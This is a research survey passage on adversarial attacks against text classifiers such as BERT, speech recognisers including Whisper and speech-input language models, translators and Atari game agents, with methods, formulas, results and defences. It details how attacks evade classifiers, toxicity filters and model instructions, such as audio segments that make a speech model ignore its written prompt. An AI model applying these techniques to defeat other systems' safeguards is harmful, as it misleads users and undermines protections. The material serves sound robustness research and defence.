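Readers can see any change to a text, whereas a small change to an image can be invisible. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) proposes four conditions that an attack on text may have to meet in place of invisibility. The altered text should keep its meaning, introduce no grammatical errors, share most of its characters with the original, and not look altered. Which conditions apply depends on the attacker's goal.

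They then checked two of the attacks above and found that both often broke the conditions they were meant to meet. People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and gave TextFooler 3.28 on average and the genetic attack 2.70. A grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. In one review, TextFooler had changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

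The inventors' own studies had been more favourable. Jin and colleagues reported a similarity score of 0.91 out of 1 for movie reviews, but they had asked readers whether the original and altered sentences were similar. Morris and colleagues argue that readers may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning.

They next tightened TextFooler's similarity limits until people agreed, on average, that the meaning survived, and added a grammar check. Against BERT, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 94.5% to 7.2% on SNLI. On short movie reviews, they also combined each search method with each set of limits:

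| Limits | TextFooler's search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Original TextFooler | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Tightened | 10.6% | 12.0% |

Changing the search method shifted the success rate by at most four percentage points, while changing the limits on allowed changes to the text shifted it by more than eighty. TextFooler had seemed better than the genetic attack largely because it allowed worse synonyms.

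The low figures cover only synonym swaps found by these two searches, so they do not prove that BERT is robust. They may also be too strict for sentiment, where a text can lose some of its meaning and still be plainly negative. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label short reviews altered by nine word attacks. For TextFooler, 85.9% of the answers matched the original label, which is not significantly below the 88.78% for unaltered reviews. The rate was 74.8% for PWWS. It was 55.4%, close to guessing, for two attacks that let a language model propose the new words, where a word that fits the sentence can easily reverse its meaning.

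Across all nine attacks, people gave 28.14% of the altered texts a different label from the original. They also mislabelled about 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for roughly 17 percentage points. One of PWWS's own examples shows how an attack can change people's labels. Its only replacement puts a 7 in the reviewer's rating of 1/10.

Other tasks leave less room for loose synonyms. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that human accuracy fell to 71.5% on TextFooler's examples from QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. In one example, TextFooler had changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer". Jin and colleagues note a similar problem with SNLI. "A kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat, but "a girl is running" does not, so a classifier is right to change its answer when "girl" replaces "kid".

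A text that keeps its label after an attack can still look unnatural. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the attacked texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the attacks would work less well than reported wherever people read the text. For example, a phishing email in odd English may pass the filter but fail to convince its recipient.

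Some attackers, however, do not need their text to look natural to readers. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who distributes illegal copies of a document. The readers know that the uploader has altered the text to avoid detection, and they do not mind as long as they can follow it. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a study in which dots or spaces between letters drastically changed the toxicity score from Google's Perspective, a tool for rating comments. The target of an insult can still read it. In both cases the text must keep its meaning, but it may look as strange as the attacker likes. Someone who adds a trigger to a web page to corrupt an automatic answer may not need the trigger to mean anything.

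### Spelling correction and adversarial training

Running a spelling checker before the classifier can undo many character attacks. Ren and colleagues left such attacks out of their comparison for this reason, giving the example of "plcae" for "place". HotFlip is especially vulnerable because it is designed to turn words into non-words. A spelling checker does not stop attacks that use synonyms or added sentences, and it can miss an edit that produces another real word.

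Adversarial training has had mixed results for text. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier on new character swaps generated during training. HotFlip's success rate fell from 98.16% to 69.32%, and the error rate on clean articles also fell, from 8.27% to 7.65%. With Miyato and colleagues' method, which trains on shifted embeddings, HotFlip still succeeded 87.43% of the time.

To defend against synonym attacks, researchers usually generated one batch of altered texts and added it to the training data. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews, which the model learned to classify almost perfectly, but it became no more robust on the test set. Jin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 11.5% to 18.7% on short movie reviews. Morris and colleagues found no significant change in a similar experiment, while Ren and colleagues reported steady improvement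 as they added up to 4,000 examples.

The time each attack takes probably explains part of the difference from images. PGD training can generate new examples against the current network at every step. An attack that takes hundreds of queries per text is far too slow for this, so the model trains on examples made against an earlier version of itself.

A model can also learn to recognise the attack without overcoming the weakness. When Jia and Liang trained a reading model on unedited AddSent sentences, its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they then moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, F1 fell to 39.2%. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers. Gradient-based adversarial training of BERT did not solve the problem either. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*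 (2019) attributes the model's better scores on distracting sentences mainly to better reading of ordinary paragraphs.

### Certified bounds over synonym sets

If each of ten words in a review has seven synonyms, there are 8¹⁰ versions of the review, or about a billion. An attack tries only a few hundred of them, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the classifier gets the rest right. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) reports that an adversarially trained character-level sentiment classifier kept 74.9% accuracy under attack. When the researchers tried every permitted substitution, the classifier got every version right for only 25.8% of the sentences.

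Interval bound propagation covers all synonym-substituted versions of a text in one calculation. It replaces each word's embedding with the range of values spanned by the word and its synonyms, then computes the output's possible range layer by layer. Suppose a classifier computes s = 2a − b for a text of two words, each represented by one number, and labels the text positive when s is above zero. If the first word and its synonyms lie between 0.4 and 0.7, and the second word and its synonyms between 0.1 and 0.3, then s is at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, so no combination of these synonyms can make the label negative.

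The ranges also contain values that belong to no word, and they tend to widen with every layer. The method may therefore fail to certify a text even when no substitution could change its classification. To keep the ranges narrow, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) trains the model to lower the upper bound on its loss, and reports 75% accuracy under attack on both IMDB and SNLI. The method needs formulas for each type of layer, and the paper had to derive new ones for LSTMs and for attention, the mechanism by which models such as BERT relate words to each other.

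*SAFER* (2020) avoids this work by treating the model as a black box. It classifies many copies of a text with randomly substituted synonyms and takes the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, a statistical argument shows that no permitted substitution can change that answer. The method works for BERT but requires running the model many times for each text.

Both guarantees cover only the listed synonyms, not misspellings, added sentences or synonyms missing from the list. The list depends on a similarity threshold. *SAFER* accepts word pairs with a similarity of at least 0.8, but Morris and colleagues needed 0.9 in a similar embedding space before people agreed that the meaning was preserved. A certified classifier may therefore have to give the same answer for texts that people would understand differently.

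*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) extends certification to newer recurrent designs. It covers seven architectures, including Mamba, LSTMs and a stateless convolutional network. Like earlier work, it uses synonym swaps in IMDB reviews. More reviews were certified for at least one of the stateful models than for the convolutional network.

### Testing classifiers in 2025 and 2026

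The attacks of 2018 and 2019 are still the usual tests. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) evaluates its defence with TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger, which alters both characters and words, and describes them as widely recognised. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) returns to genetic algorithms. Criticism of synonym attacks has had some influence on which attacks researchers test. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which strengthens the text half of a model that matches images with captions, uses character edits because word swaps often change the meaning. It cites a finding that 56.5% of one set of attacks changed the meaning. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) also says that tests should check meaning, fluency and validity as well as the label.

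Success rates from different studies are not always comparable. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides the number of changed answers by the number of all test texts, including those the model had already misclassified. If a model classifies 80% of the texts correctly and the attack makes all of those answers wrong, the success rate by this formula is 80%. Alzantot and colleagues attacked only correctly classified texts, so they would have reported the same result as 100%.

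The scores in this section come from LSTMs, convolutional networks and models of BERT's generation, so they do not show how well a large language model of 2026 would classify the same texts. TextFooler's weak transfer on IMDB also suggests that old adversarial examples are a poor test of a new model, which may score well on them only because the attack targeted a different model.

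## Speech recognisers and translators, whose output is a sequence

The 2016 attack on recurrent networks tried to produce chosen output sequences, but these were only artificial sequences of numbers. By 2018, researchers could make a speech recogniser transcribe a recording as any sentence they chose. Translation models were harder to control, mainly because their input is text.

The damage from an attack is awkward to measure when the output is a whole sentence. The usual score for a recogniser is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a recogniser transcribes "open the front door" as "open a door", it substitutes one word and drops another, so the rate is 2/4 = 50%. Enough inserted words can push the rate above 100%. The usual score for a translator is BLEU, which counts the short runs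 of words that a translation shares with a reference translation.

Neither score has a useful gradient, because a tiny change to a recording usually leaves the transcript and its score unchanged, and the score jumps when a word does change.

### Houdini: a loss tied to the score

Earlier attacks got round this by raising the loss used in training, but a higher training loss does not guarantee more wrong words. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, built a smooth loss that includes the score itself. Write g(x, y) for the network's score for the correct transcript y of recording x, and g(x, ŷ) for its score for a wrong transcript ŷ. The Houdini loss is

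H = P( γ > g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) ) · ℓ(ŷ, y),

where γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution and ℓ is the word error rate between the two transcripts.

Suppose the word error rate is 50%. When the correct transcript leads by one point, the probability is 16% and H is 0.08; when the wrong one leads by one point, the probability is 84% and H is 0.42. As the wrong transcript's lead grows, H approaches 0.5, the actual word error rate, but never exceeds it. Every small change in the scores changes H slightly, so an attacker can follow its gradient.

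Cisse and colleagues tested Houdini on a recogniser with seven LSTM layers and a word error rate of 12% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. At the smallest of four perturbation budgets, an attack using the training loss raised the error rate to 20%, and Houdini raised it to about 46%. The rival transcript ŷ was always "Forty Two" in this test. With ŷ fixed, ℓ scales the gradient without changing its direction, so the gain probably came from contrasting the correct transcript with a rival rather than from using the word error rate.

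About 100 listeners compared attacked clips with the originals and could tell 53.73% of them apart, against 50% for guessing. The researchers then played clips to an Android phone running Google Voice, whose model they had no access to. It transcribed the originals almost correctly, but transcribed the attacked version of "Her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted". They print two such cases and give no success rate, so the evidence that the attack transfers to other models is weak.

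The same loss works with other scores. For a network that locates a person's joints in a photograph, attacks using Houdini reduced the share of correctly placed joints to zero within about 100 steps, while attacks using the training loss had not done so after 300. For semantic segmentation, Houdini halved the standard score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, with a perturbation about 30% weaker than the training loss required. Cisse and colleagues also made one network produce an output they had chosen, the outline of a cartoon minion in a street scene. With chosen outputs, Houdini's advantage over the training loss was often small or absent.

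Cisse and colleagues could not make a speech recogniser produce a transcription of their choice. When they aimed for "a green thank saint frenzier", the recogniser returned "a green thanked saint fredstus savia", and targets that sounded less like the original audio gave worse results. They concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech than on images.

### Any sentence from any recording

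In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a recurrent speech recogniser, and made it produce every target transcription they tried. The recogniser receives 16,000 numbers for each second of audio, splits them into 50 frames and computes which frequencies each frame contains. For each frame, an LSTM then assigns a probability to every letter, the space and a blank symbol. To turn frames into text, the recogniser merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so "a a b _ _ b" becomes "abb".

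Many frame sequences, called alignments, reduce to the same text. The loss that trains DeepSpeech, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), adds up the probabilities of all of them and takes the negative logarithm. Take a clip of two frames. The letter "a" has probability 0.6 in the first and 0.5 in the second, and the blank has 0.3 and 0.4. Three alignments give the text "a":

- "a a", with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
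- "a _", with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- "_ a", with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

The text "a" therefore has probability 0.69 and a CTC loss of 0.37. Longer clips have far too many alignments to list, but a standard algorithm sums their probabilities efficiently. The attacker does not have to decide in advance which frame should hold which letter.

Carlini and Wagner measured loudness in decibels, with dB(x) equal to 20·log₁₀ of the largest value in the recording. For a target sentence t, they set out to

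minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC(x + δ, t) subject to dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ,

where c weighs success against quietness and τ is the loudness limit. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start with a generous limit τ.
2. Follow the gradient, back through the network and the frequency analysis, until DeepSpeech outputs exactly t.
3. Lower τ and continue from the perturbation just found.
4. Stop when no perturbation under the limit works, and keep the last one that did.

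Carlini and Wagner (2018) took 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public speech collection, and chose ten random wrong sentences as targets for each. All 1,000 attacks made the recogniser output the target sentence exactly. The perturbation was on average 31 decibels quieter than the speech, roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. Each attack took up to 5,000 steps and about an hour on one graphics card.

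| Attack on DeepSpeech | Mean distortion | Peak of perturbation relative to original |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to a chosen sentence | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| The same, with a refined loss | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Classical music to a chosen sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech to text at 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Speech to silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

The refined loss avoids unnecessary changes that the CTC loss makes to the audio. If DeepSpeech already transcribes the audio as "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", the CTC loss still pushes the "A" to sound more like an "A". The refined loss keeps the alignment that the first attack found and stops pushing a letter once it is the most likely one in its frame. However, the result is only sure to work on a decoder that picks the most likely symbol in every frame. With a decoder that weighs several alignments at once, the transcript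 often moves towards the target without matching it.

FGSM, the single-step attack from image research, could garble a transcript but not produce a chosen one. It lowered the CTC loss at first, but the loss then stopped falling. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the frequency analysis and the many LSTM steps, which make the loss much less linear than it is for image classifiers.

### From the file to the room

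DeepSpeech received all of these recordings as files. Because the attack searches for the quietest perturbation that works, random noise too weak to affect the transcription of ordinary speech was enough to defeat it. Carlini and Wagner could make the perturbation survive such noise by making it about 10 decibels louder, and MP3 compression by making it about 15 decibels louder. It still failed when they played the recording through a loudspeaker.

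Playback changes a sound in several ways at once. Loudspeakers and microphones drop some frequencies, walls return echoes, and the room and equipment add noise. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, simulated all of this during the search:

minimise the average over h and w of [ L( h ∗ (x + B(δ)) + w, t ) + c‖δ‖ ].

Here B keeps only the part of the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz, h is the echo pattern of a real room, ∗ applies that pattern to the sound, and w is random noise. They drew h from 615 recorded echo patterns so the result would not depend on one room.

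They hid three short phrases, such as "open the door", in two four-second music clips and played them to DeepSpeech from half a metre away and over FM radio. For each of the six combinations of phrase and clip, they found a version that worked ten times out of ten both ways. Finding each version involved playing about 500 candidates over more than 18 hours, so the 100% success rate applies to the best candidates rather than to the method in general.

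The perturbations were also loud. In the best case, the music had about 22 times the power of the perturbation. In the worst case, where "ok google" was hidden in a Bach cello suite, the music had barely more power than the perturbation. Between 32% and 56% of listeners noticed something abnormal, though none made out the phrase. Even with eight phrases to choose from, at most two of the 25 listeners per clip picked the right one.

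*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) questioned whether quiet perturbations are inaudible. Listeners reported noise in 66% of clips made with Carlini and Wagner's method and in 19% of clean clips. Qin and colleagues used auditory masking, the effect by which a loud tone hides weaker sounds at nearby frequencies. They computed how much masking the recording provides at each moment and penalised only the part of the perturbation that rose above that level, so the perturbation could be fairly strong where the speech covered it. Listeners reported noise in 23% of these clips, not significantly more than in clean ones, and all 1,000 attacks still produced the chosen sentence.

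Making the examples work in a room also made their noise easier to hear. In simulated rooms, Carlini and Wagner's examples and the masked ones never worked. Training against random room echoes raised the success rate to 63%, but every listener heard noise. Adding masking lowered the success rate to about 50%, and 83% of listeners still heard noise. Qin and colleagues did not get their examples to work in a real room. *Imperio* (2019) reports an over-the-air attack on Kaldi, a recogniser that combines a neural network with older statistical methods. The attack needs no knowledge of the room.

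### Steering translations and summaries

In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) attacked two LSTM models, one that translates English into German and one that summarises news sentences. They found it trivial to make just any change to the output, so they chose two harder goals.

The first was an output with no word in common with the original. At each output position t, the model gives every dictionary word a score. With sₜ for the original word at that position, the loss is

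sum over t of max( −κ, score of sₜ − highest score of any other word ),

where κ is a safety margin. The loss falls as rivals overtake the original words. It compares outputs only position by position, however, and so does the test for success. One summary changed from "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world". That counts as a success, although "a", "the" and "world" appear in both.

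The second goal was to make chosen keywords appear anywhere in the output. For each keyword, the loss uses the smallest gap, across all positions, between the keyword's score and the top word's. If a keyword trails by 4, 1.5 and 3 points at three positions, the attack works on the second. Once a keyword has the top score at a position, the loss excludes that position for the other keywords, so the attack doesn't try to put two keywords in the same place.

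The search for input words met the problem that Papernot and colleagues had faced in 2016. When Cheng and colleagues optimised the word embeddings freely and took the nearest real words at the end, all 100 attempts to insert keywords failed. They therefore returned to real words at every step:

1. Compute the gradient and move the embeddings of all input words at once.
2. Shrink each word's change, and cancel it entirely if it is small, so that most words stay as they were.
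3. Replace every shifted embedding with the nearest one in the dictionary.

A further penalty discourages embeddings that lie far from any real word.

| Goal | Summaries: success | Words changed (of 30.1) | Translations: success | Words changed (of 11.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every position different | 86.0% | 2.17 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 99.8% | 2.04 | 100.0% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 96.5% | 4.96 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
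| Three keywords | 43.0% | 8.86 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

Forcing three keywords into a translation thus required changing almost half of the input. Some of the successes also may not be errors. To get "police arrest" into a summary about food shortages in North Korea, the attack changed the opening to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". A summary that mentions police and an arrest is not clearly wrong for that input. Cheng and colleagues report that only 2.2% of their altered sentences changed sentiment, but a sentence can keep its sentiment and lose its meaning, as "Two men wearing dog Leon comes in the air" does.

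They conclude that sequence models are more robust than image classifiers because the input is discrete and the possible outputs are almost endless. The speech results suggest that the type of input matters more than the number of possible outputs. The recogniser that Qin and colleagues attacked is also a sequence-to-sequence model with attention and has just as many possible outputs, yet they obtained full sentences every time. One second of audio has 16,000 numbers that an attacker can each shift slightly, while an English sentence in the translation test had about a dozen words, and every replacement is visible.

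### Large speech models in 2025 and 2026

Many recent studies attack Whisper, OpenAI's freely available recogniser, and models that accept speech alongside written instructions. Some look for one sound that works on any recording. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) describes short audio segments that silence a model that takes both speech and text, or make it ignore its written instruction and do another task, with success rates above 95%. Some segments work only on speech from certain speakers, such as those of one gender or language. *SoundBreak* (2026) altered only the audio input of a model that also processes images and text, which reduced the model's accuracy on questions about video clips from 95.6% to 3.9%.

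Defences stop some of these attacks. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) suggests that a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, could protect Whisper from attacks that suppress part of its output. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter and seven other defences. An earlier attack that silences Whisper raised the word error rate to 99.52% on the undefended model, but the rate stayed close to normal under most of the defences.

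The paper's own attack alters the internal features that another speech network computes from the recording, rather than adding noise to the recording itself. It changes these features by at most 10%, then uses a vocoder, a network that generates audio, to rebuild the sound. The table gives word error rates for a small version of Whisper on English speech.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | AudioPure (cleans the audio with a generative model) |
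|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.72% | 6.45% | 6.17% |
| PGD | 61.06% | 8.69% | 16.28% | 8.38% |
| Silencing sound | 99.52% | 6.11% | 7.52% | 6.80% |
| Rebuilt speech | 75.43% | 71.26% | 68.39% | 70.86% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the defences were built for added noise and no common perturbation budget covers both kinds of change. But ten volunteers who transcribed the rebuilt speech made errors in only 5.47% of words, and judged 86% of the clips indistinguishable from the originals. In a small test with a loudspeaker and smartphones, the recogniser's word error rate was 78.23%, against 7.45% for clean speech played the same way. This attack only garbles the transcript, which can succeed despite far more distortion from the room than forcing a chosen sentence can.

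Whether an attack transfers depends on the models involved. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) found that attacks built on one CTC-based recogniser work on others of that type but not on Whisper, which writes its transcript one word piece at a time. Changing the surrogate model or the attack method did not alter this result. Liao and colleagues made their rebuilt speech using Whisper, and it produced error rates of about 40% on two CTC-based recognisers.

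Attacks transfer best from a public model to private models fine-tuned from it. Many organisations take a model such as Whisper, train it further on their own recordings and keep the result secret. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) attacked only the public originals, using noise at least 27 decibels below the speech. The attacks raised the private versions' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6% across four models and three languages.

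Ordinary adversarial training lowered the error rate under attack to 42.8%. Nafez and colleagues lowered it to 27.8% by training partly on attacks against the public original model, since those are the ones an outsider can build, and by keeping the new model's internal response to attacked speech close to the original's response to clean speech. Errors on clean speech rose from 16.4% to 18.9%.

They also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker applies the same defence to a copy of the public model and attacks that copy. Error rates in Polish and Portuguese ranged from 37.2% to 48.9%, compared with 17.2% to 32.7% for attacks on the public original. The defence trains the model only on noise added to the waveform, which Liao and colleagues' attack avoids.

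## Atari agents attacked through their screen

A wrong move in a game affects what comes next, unlike an error in a transcript. In 2017, several research groups showed that small changes to the screen image can make agents trained on Atari video games play badly. Some attacks altered every frame with FGSM, the one-step method from image research. Others altered only the frames where a wrong move would do serious harm, and still others steered the agent towards a situation the attacker had chosen.

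### Rewards, returns and action values

At each time step, an agent trained by reinforcement learning receives an observation, here the latest images from the screen, and chooses an action, such as moving a paddle up. It then receives a reward, usually the change in score. The agent's policy is the function it uses to choose actions, and the return is the total reward over an episode, such as one full game.

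Many actions pay off only later, so an agent needs an estimate of their long-term worth. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π∗s*, define the value of an action a in a situation s as

Q(s, a) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₖ is the reward k steps later, assuming that the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a point won three steps from now adds about 0.73 to the value.

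Most of the early attacks targeted agents trained with one of three algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) instead train a network that gives each action a probability. TRPO limits how much each update can change these probabilities. A3C learns from many copies of the game at once and also estimates the value of the current situation, which is the return the agent can expect from there.

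### One gradient step on every frame

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained agents with all three algorithms on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each agent received the last four frames in greyscale, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1. The researchers attacked up to three of the best agents for each game and algorithm, and averaged the return over ten episodes.

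FGSM raises the loss for the correct label, but a game frame has no correct label. Huang and colleagues used the agent's own preferred action, on the assumption that a well-trained agent usually chooses well. If p(a*) is the probability of that action, the loss is

J = −log p(a*),

and the attack changes every brightness value by ε in the direction that raises J.

For DQN, this gradient is almost always zero. The agent puts all its weight on the action with the highest value, and a tiny change to the image rarely alters which action that is. Huang and colleagues therefore turned the values into probabilities with the softmax function:

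p(a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / sum over all actions b of exp(Q(s, b)).

If two actions have values of 2 and 0, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and the loss is 0.127. A perturbation that lowers the first value to 1.9 does not yet change the agent's choice, but it raises the loss to 0.139, so the attacker can tell which direction helps. The attacker uses the softmax only to compute the attack, and the agent still takes the action with the highest value.

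With ε = 0.001, the attack often cut the return by at least half. Agents trained with DQN were the most fragile, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Kos and Song (2017) found in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* that an A3C agent played Pong well despite random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel, but FGSM succeeded with far smaller changes.

An ordinary screen could not display a change of 0.001. Images usually store brightness in 256 steps (8 bits), each about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so rounding to the nearest step removes the perturbation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the altered and original inputs are identical in 8-bit form. An attacker would have to change the numbers inside the computer after it has read the screen. The result is better evidence of a weakness in the network than of a practical attack on a real screen.

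They also tested an attack that concentrates the same total change on the most influential pixels. With 28,224 input values, ε = 0.001 allows a total change of about 28, enough to turn about 28 values from black to white. For a given ε, this attack reduced the return most. In one Pong frame, it drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. A screen could show such a change, but a person might notice it.

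A later paper, *ARB4WM*, reports that perturbations aimed at an agent's value estimates, or at its internal prediction of what happens next, can do as much damage as those aimed at its choice of action.

### Transfer between agents and between games

Image classifiers trained for the same task often learn from the same pictures, which might help explain why adversarial examples transfer between them. Game-playing agents gather their own training data, which depends on the training algorithm and even on the network's random starting weights. Huang and colleagues therefore thought two agents might learn to process the screen so differently that attacks would not transfer.

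Perturbations computed on one agent also significantly lowered the return of other agents in most games, particularly at larger values of ε. The attack was weaker when the second agent had trained with the same algorithm from different starting weights, and weaker still when it had trained with a different algorithm. Perturbations concentrated on a few pixels, however, were in most cases almost as effective against agents trained with a different algorithm. An attacker who can train an agent on the same game thus doesn't need access to the victim's weights.

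Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, had already found that adversarial examples transferred between two DQNs, although both networks had learned from the same recorded experience. They used this transfer to interfere with an agent during training, whereas Huang and colleagues attacked agents that had finished learning.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2021) computed a perturbation for one random frame and added it to every frame of another episode. Korkmaz measured the damage on a scale where 0 means an unharmed score and 1 means the score of an agent that always takes the worst action. Across six Atari games, the reused perturbation caused damage of between 0.52 and 1.00, while random noise of the same strength caused at most 0.08. Perturbations computed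 in a different game caused damage of between 0.31 and 0.99.

Korkmaz takes this as evidence that agents in different games rely on similar fragile patterns, in line with Ilyas and colleagues' explanation for image classifiers. But the effect depends on how the attacker computes the perturbation. With a second method, the reused perturbations scored from 0.02 to 1.00.

### Why researchers count lost points

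An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the classifier gives the wrong label. Korkmaz points out that reinforcement learning has no such test, because nobody has recorded the right action for each frame. An attack may change the agent's action to one that is no worse, so researchers measure how much return the agent loses.

In Pong, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is on the far side of the screen, because the paddle has time to return, but it loses a point when the ball is about to pass. In a driving game, one steering mistake near a bend can cause a crash that ends the episode.

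Korkmaz's results for the game James Bond show that counting changed actions alone can be misleading. A fresh perturbation for every frame did little damage (0.10 on the scale above), while a single reused perturbation did much more (0.61). The fresh perturbations pushed the agent towards a different action each time, but the reused one kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear the obstacles.

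### Choosing the moment to strike

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Lin, Hong and colleagues argued that attacking every frame is wasteful and easier to detect. Ideally, an attacker with a limited number of interventions would find the set of time steps that reduces the agent's reward most. But an episode of L steps has 2ᴸ possible sets, more than 10³⁰ for 100 steps, and every intervention changes the frames that follow.

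Lin and colleagues replaced this search with a simple rule. At each step they compute the gap between the probabilities of the most and least preferred actions,

c(s) = max p(a) − min p(a),

and attack only if the gap reaches a threshold. For DQN, they obtain the probabilities from the action values with the softmax function. With two actions valued at 2 and 0, the gap is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. With values of 1.0 and 0.9 it is only 0.05, because either action will do. A threshold of 0.5 therefore selects the first situation and skips the second.

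Huang and colleagues only pushed the agent away from its preferred action, whereas Lin and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack to make the agent take its least preferred action. They allowed changes of up to 0.007 per pixel, nearly two 8-bit brightness steps. In their Pong example, a perturbation at step 84 changed the agent's action from "up" to "down", and it missed the ball. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far away, didn't affect the score.

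Lin and colleagues tested the timed attack on DQN and A3C agents in Ms. Pacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. On average, it lowered the return as much as a constant attack while altering only 25% of the frames. They tried many thresholds and reported the lowest attack rate that matched the constant attack, so an attacker who has to fix the threshold in advance may need to alter more frames. The right threshold also depends on the scale of the action values. Values of 10 and 9 give a gap of 0.46 after a softmax, but values of 1.0 and 0.9, which have the same ratio, give a gap of about 0.05.

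Kos and Song proposed a different rule for attacking an A3C agent playing Pong. They perturbed frames when the agent's estimate of the situation's value exceeded 1.4, reasoning that the agent was then close to winning a reward. This changed about 120 frames per episode and was very effective. Perturbing every tenth frame changed about 125 but did much less damage.

The two rules can give different results. The table applies both rules to four invented situations, each with two possible actions, for an agent that always takes the better action.

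| Values of the two actions | Value of the situation | Gap | Value rule (above 1.4) | Gap rule (0.5 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 0 | 2.0 | 0.76 | attack | attack |
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.05 | wait | wait |
| 2.0 and 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.05 | attack | wait |
| 0.5 and −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.76 | wait | attack |

In the third row, the agent does well whichever action it takes, so the intervention triggered by the value rule is wasted. In the fourth, the agent is in a poor position and a mistake would make it much worse, but the value rule doesn't trigger an intervention.

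Kos and Song also saved computing time by calculating a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between, which worked as well as calculating a new one for every frame. This fits Korkmaz's later finding that one perturbation can work across a whole episode. Reusing a perturbation does not make the attack harder to detect, because the attack still alters every frame.

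### Looking further ahead

Neither rule considers what happens after the attacked step. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to predict the next few states of the game. Their attack works as follows:

1. Predict where the game will be in a few steps if the agent plays normally.
2. Make the same prediction for every short sequence of wrong actions that the attacker could force.
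3. Compare the outcomes using a measure of danger, such as the car's distance from the middle of the road.
4. Attack if the worst sequence raises the danger by more than a threshold. Otherwise wait one step and start again.

In Pong and Breakout, attacking two steps was enough to make the paddle miss the ball. Attacking one was not, presumably because the agent could still correct its position. The gap rule needed six steps in Pong and five in Breakout for a similar effect. In the driving simulator TORCS, attacking one step was enough to cause a crash, while the gap rule needed about 80 of the 400 steps in an episode.

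The driving test showed a flaw in the gap rule, which often timed attacks for straight roads. The agent strongly preferred one action there because driving straight earned the most reward, but a wrong turn was not critical. The look-ahead attack tended to strike at corners, where the car was unstable.

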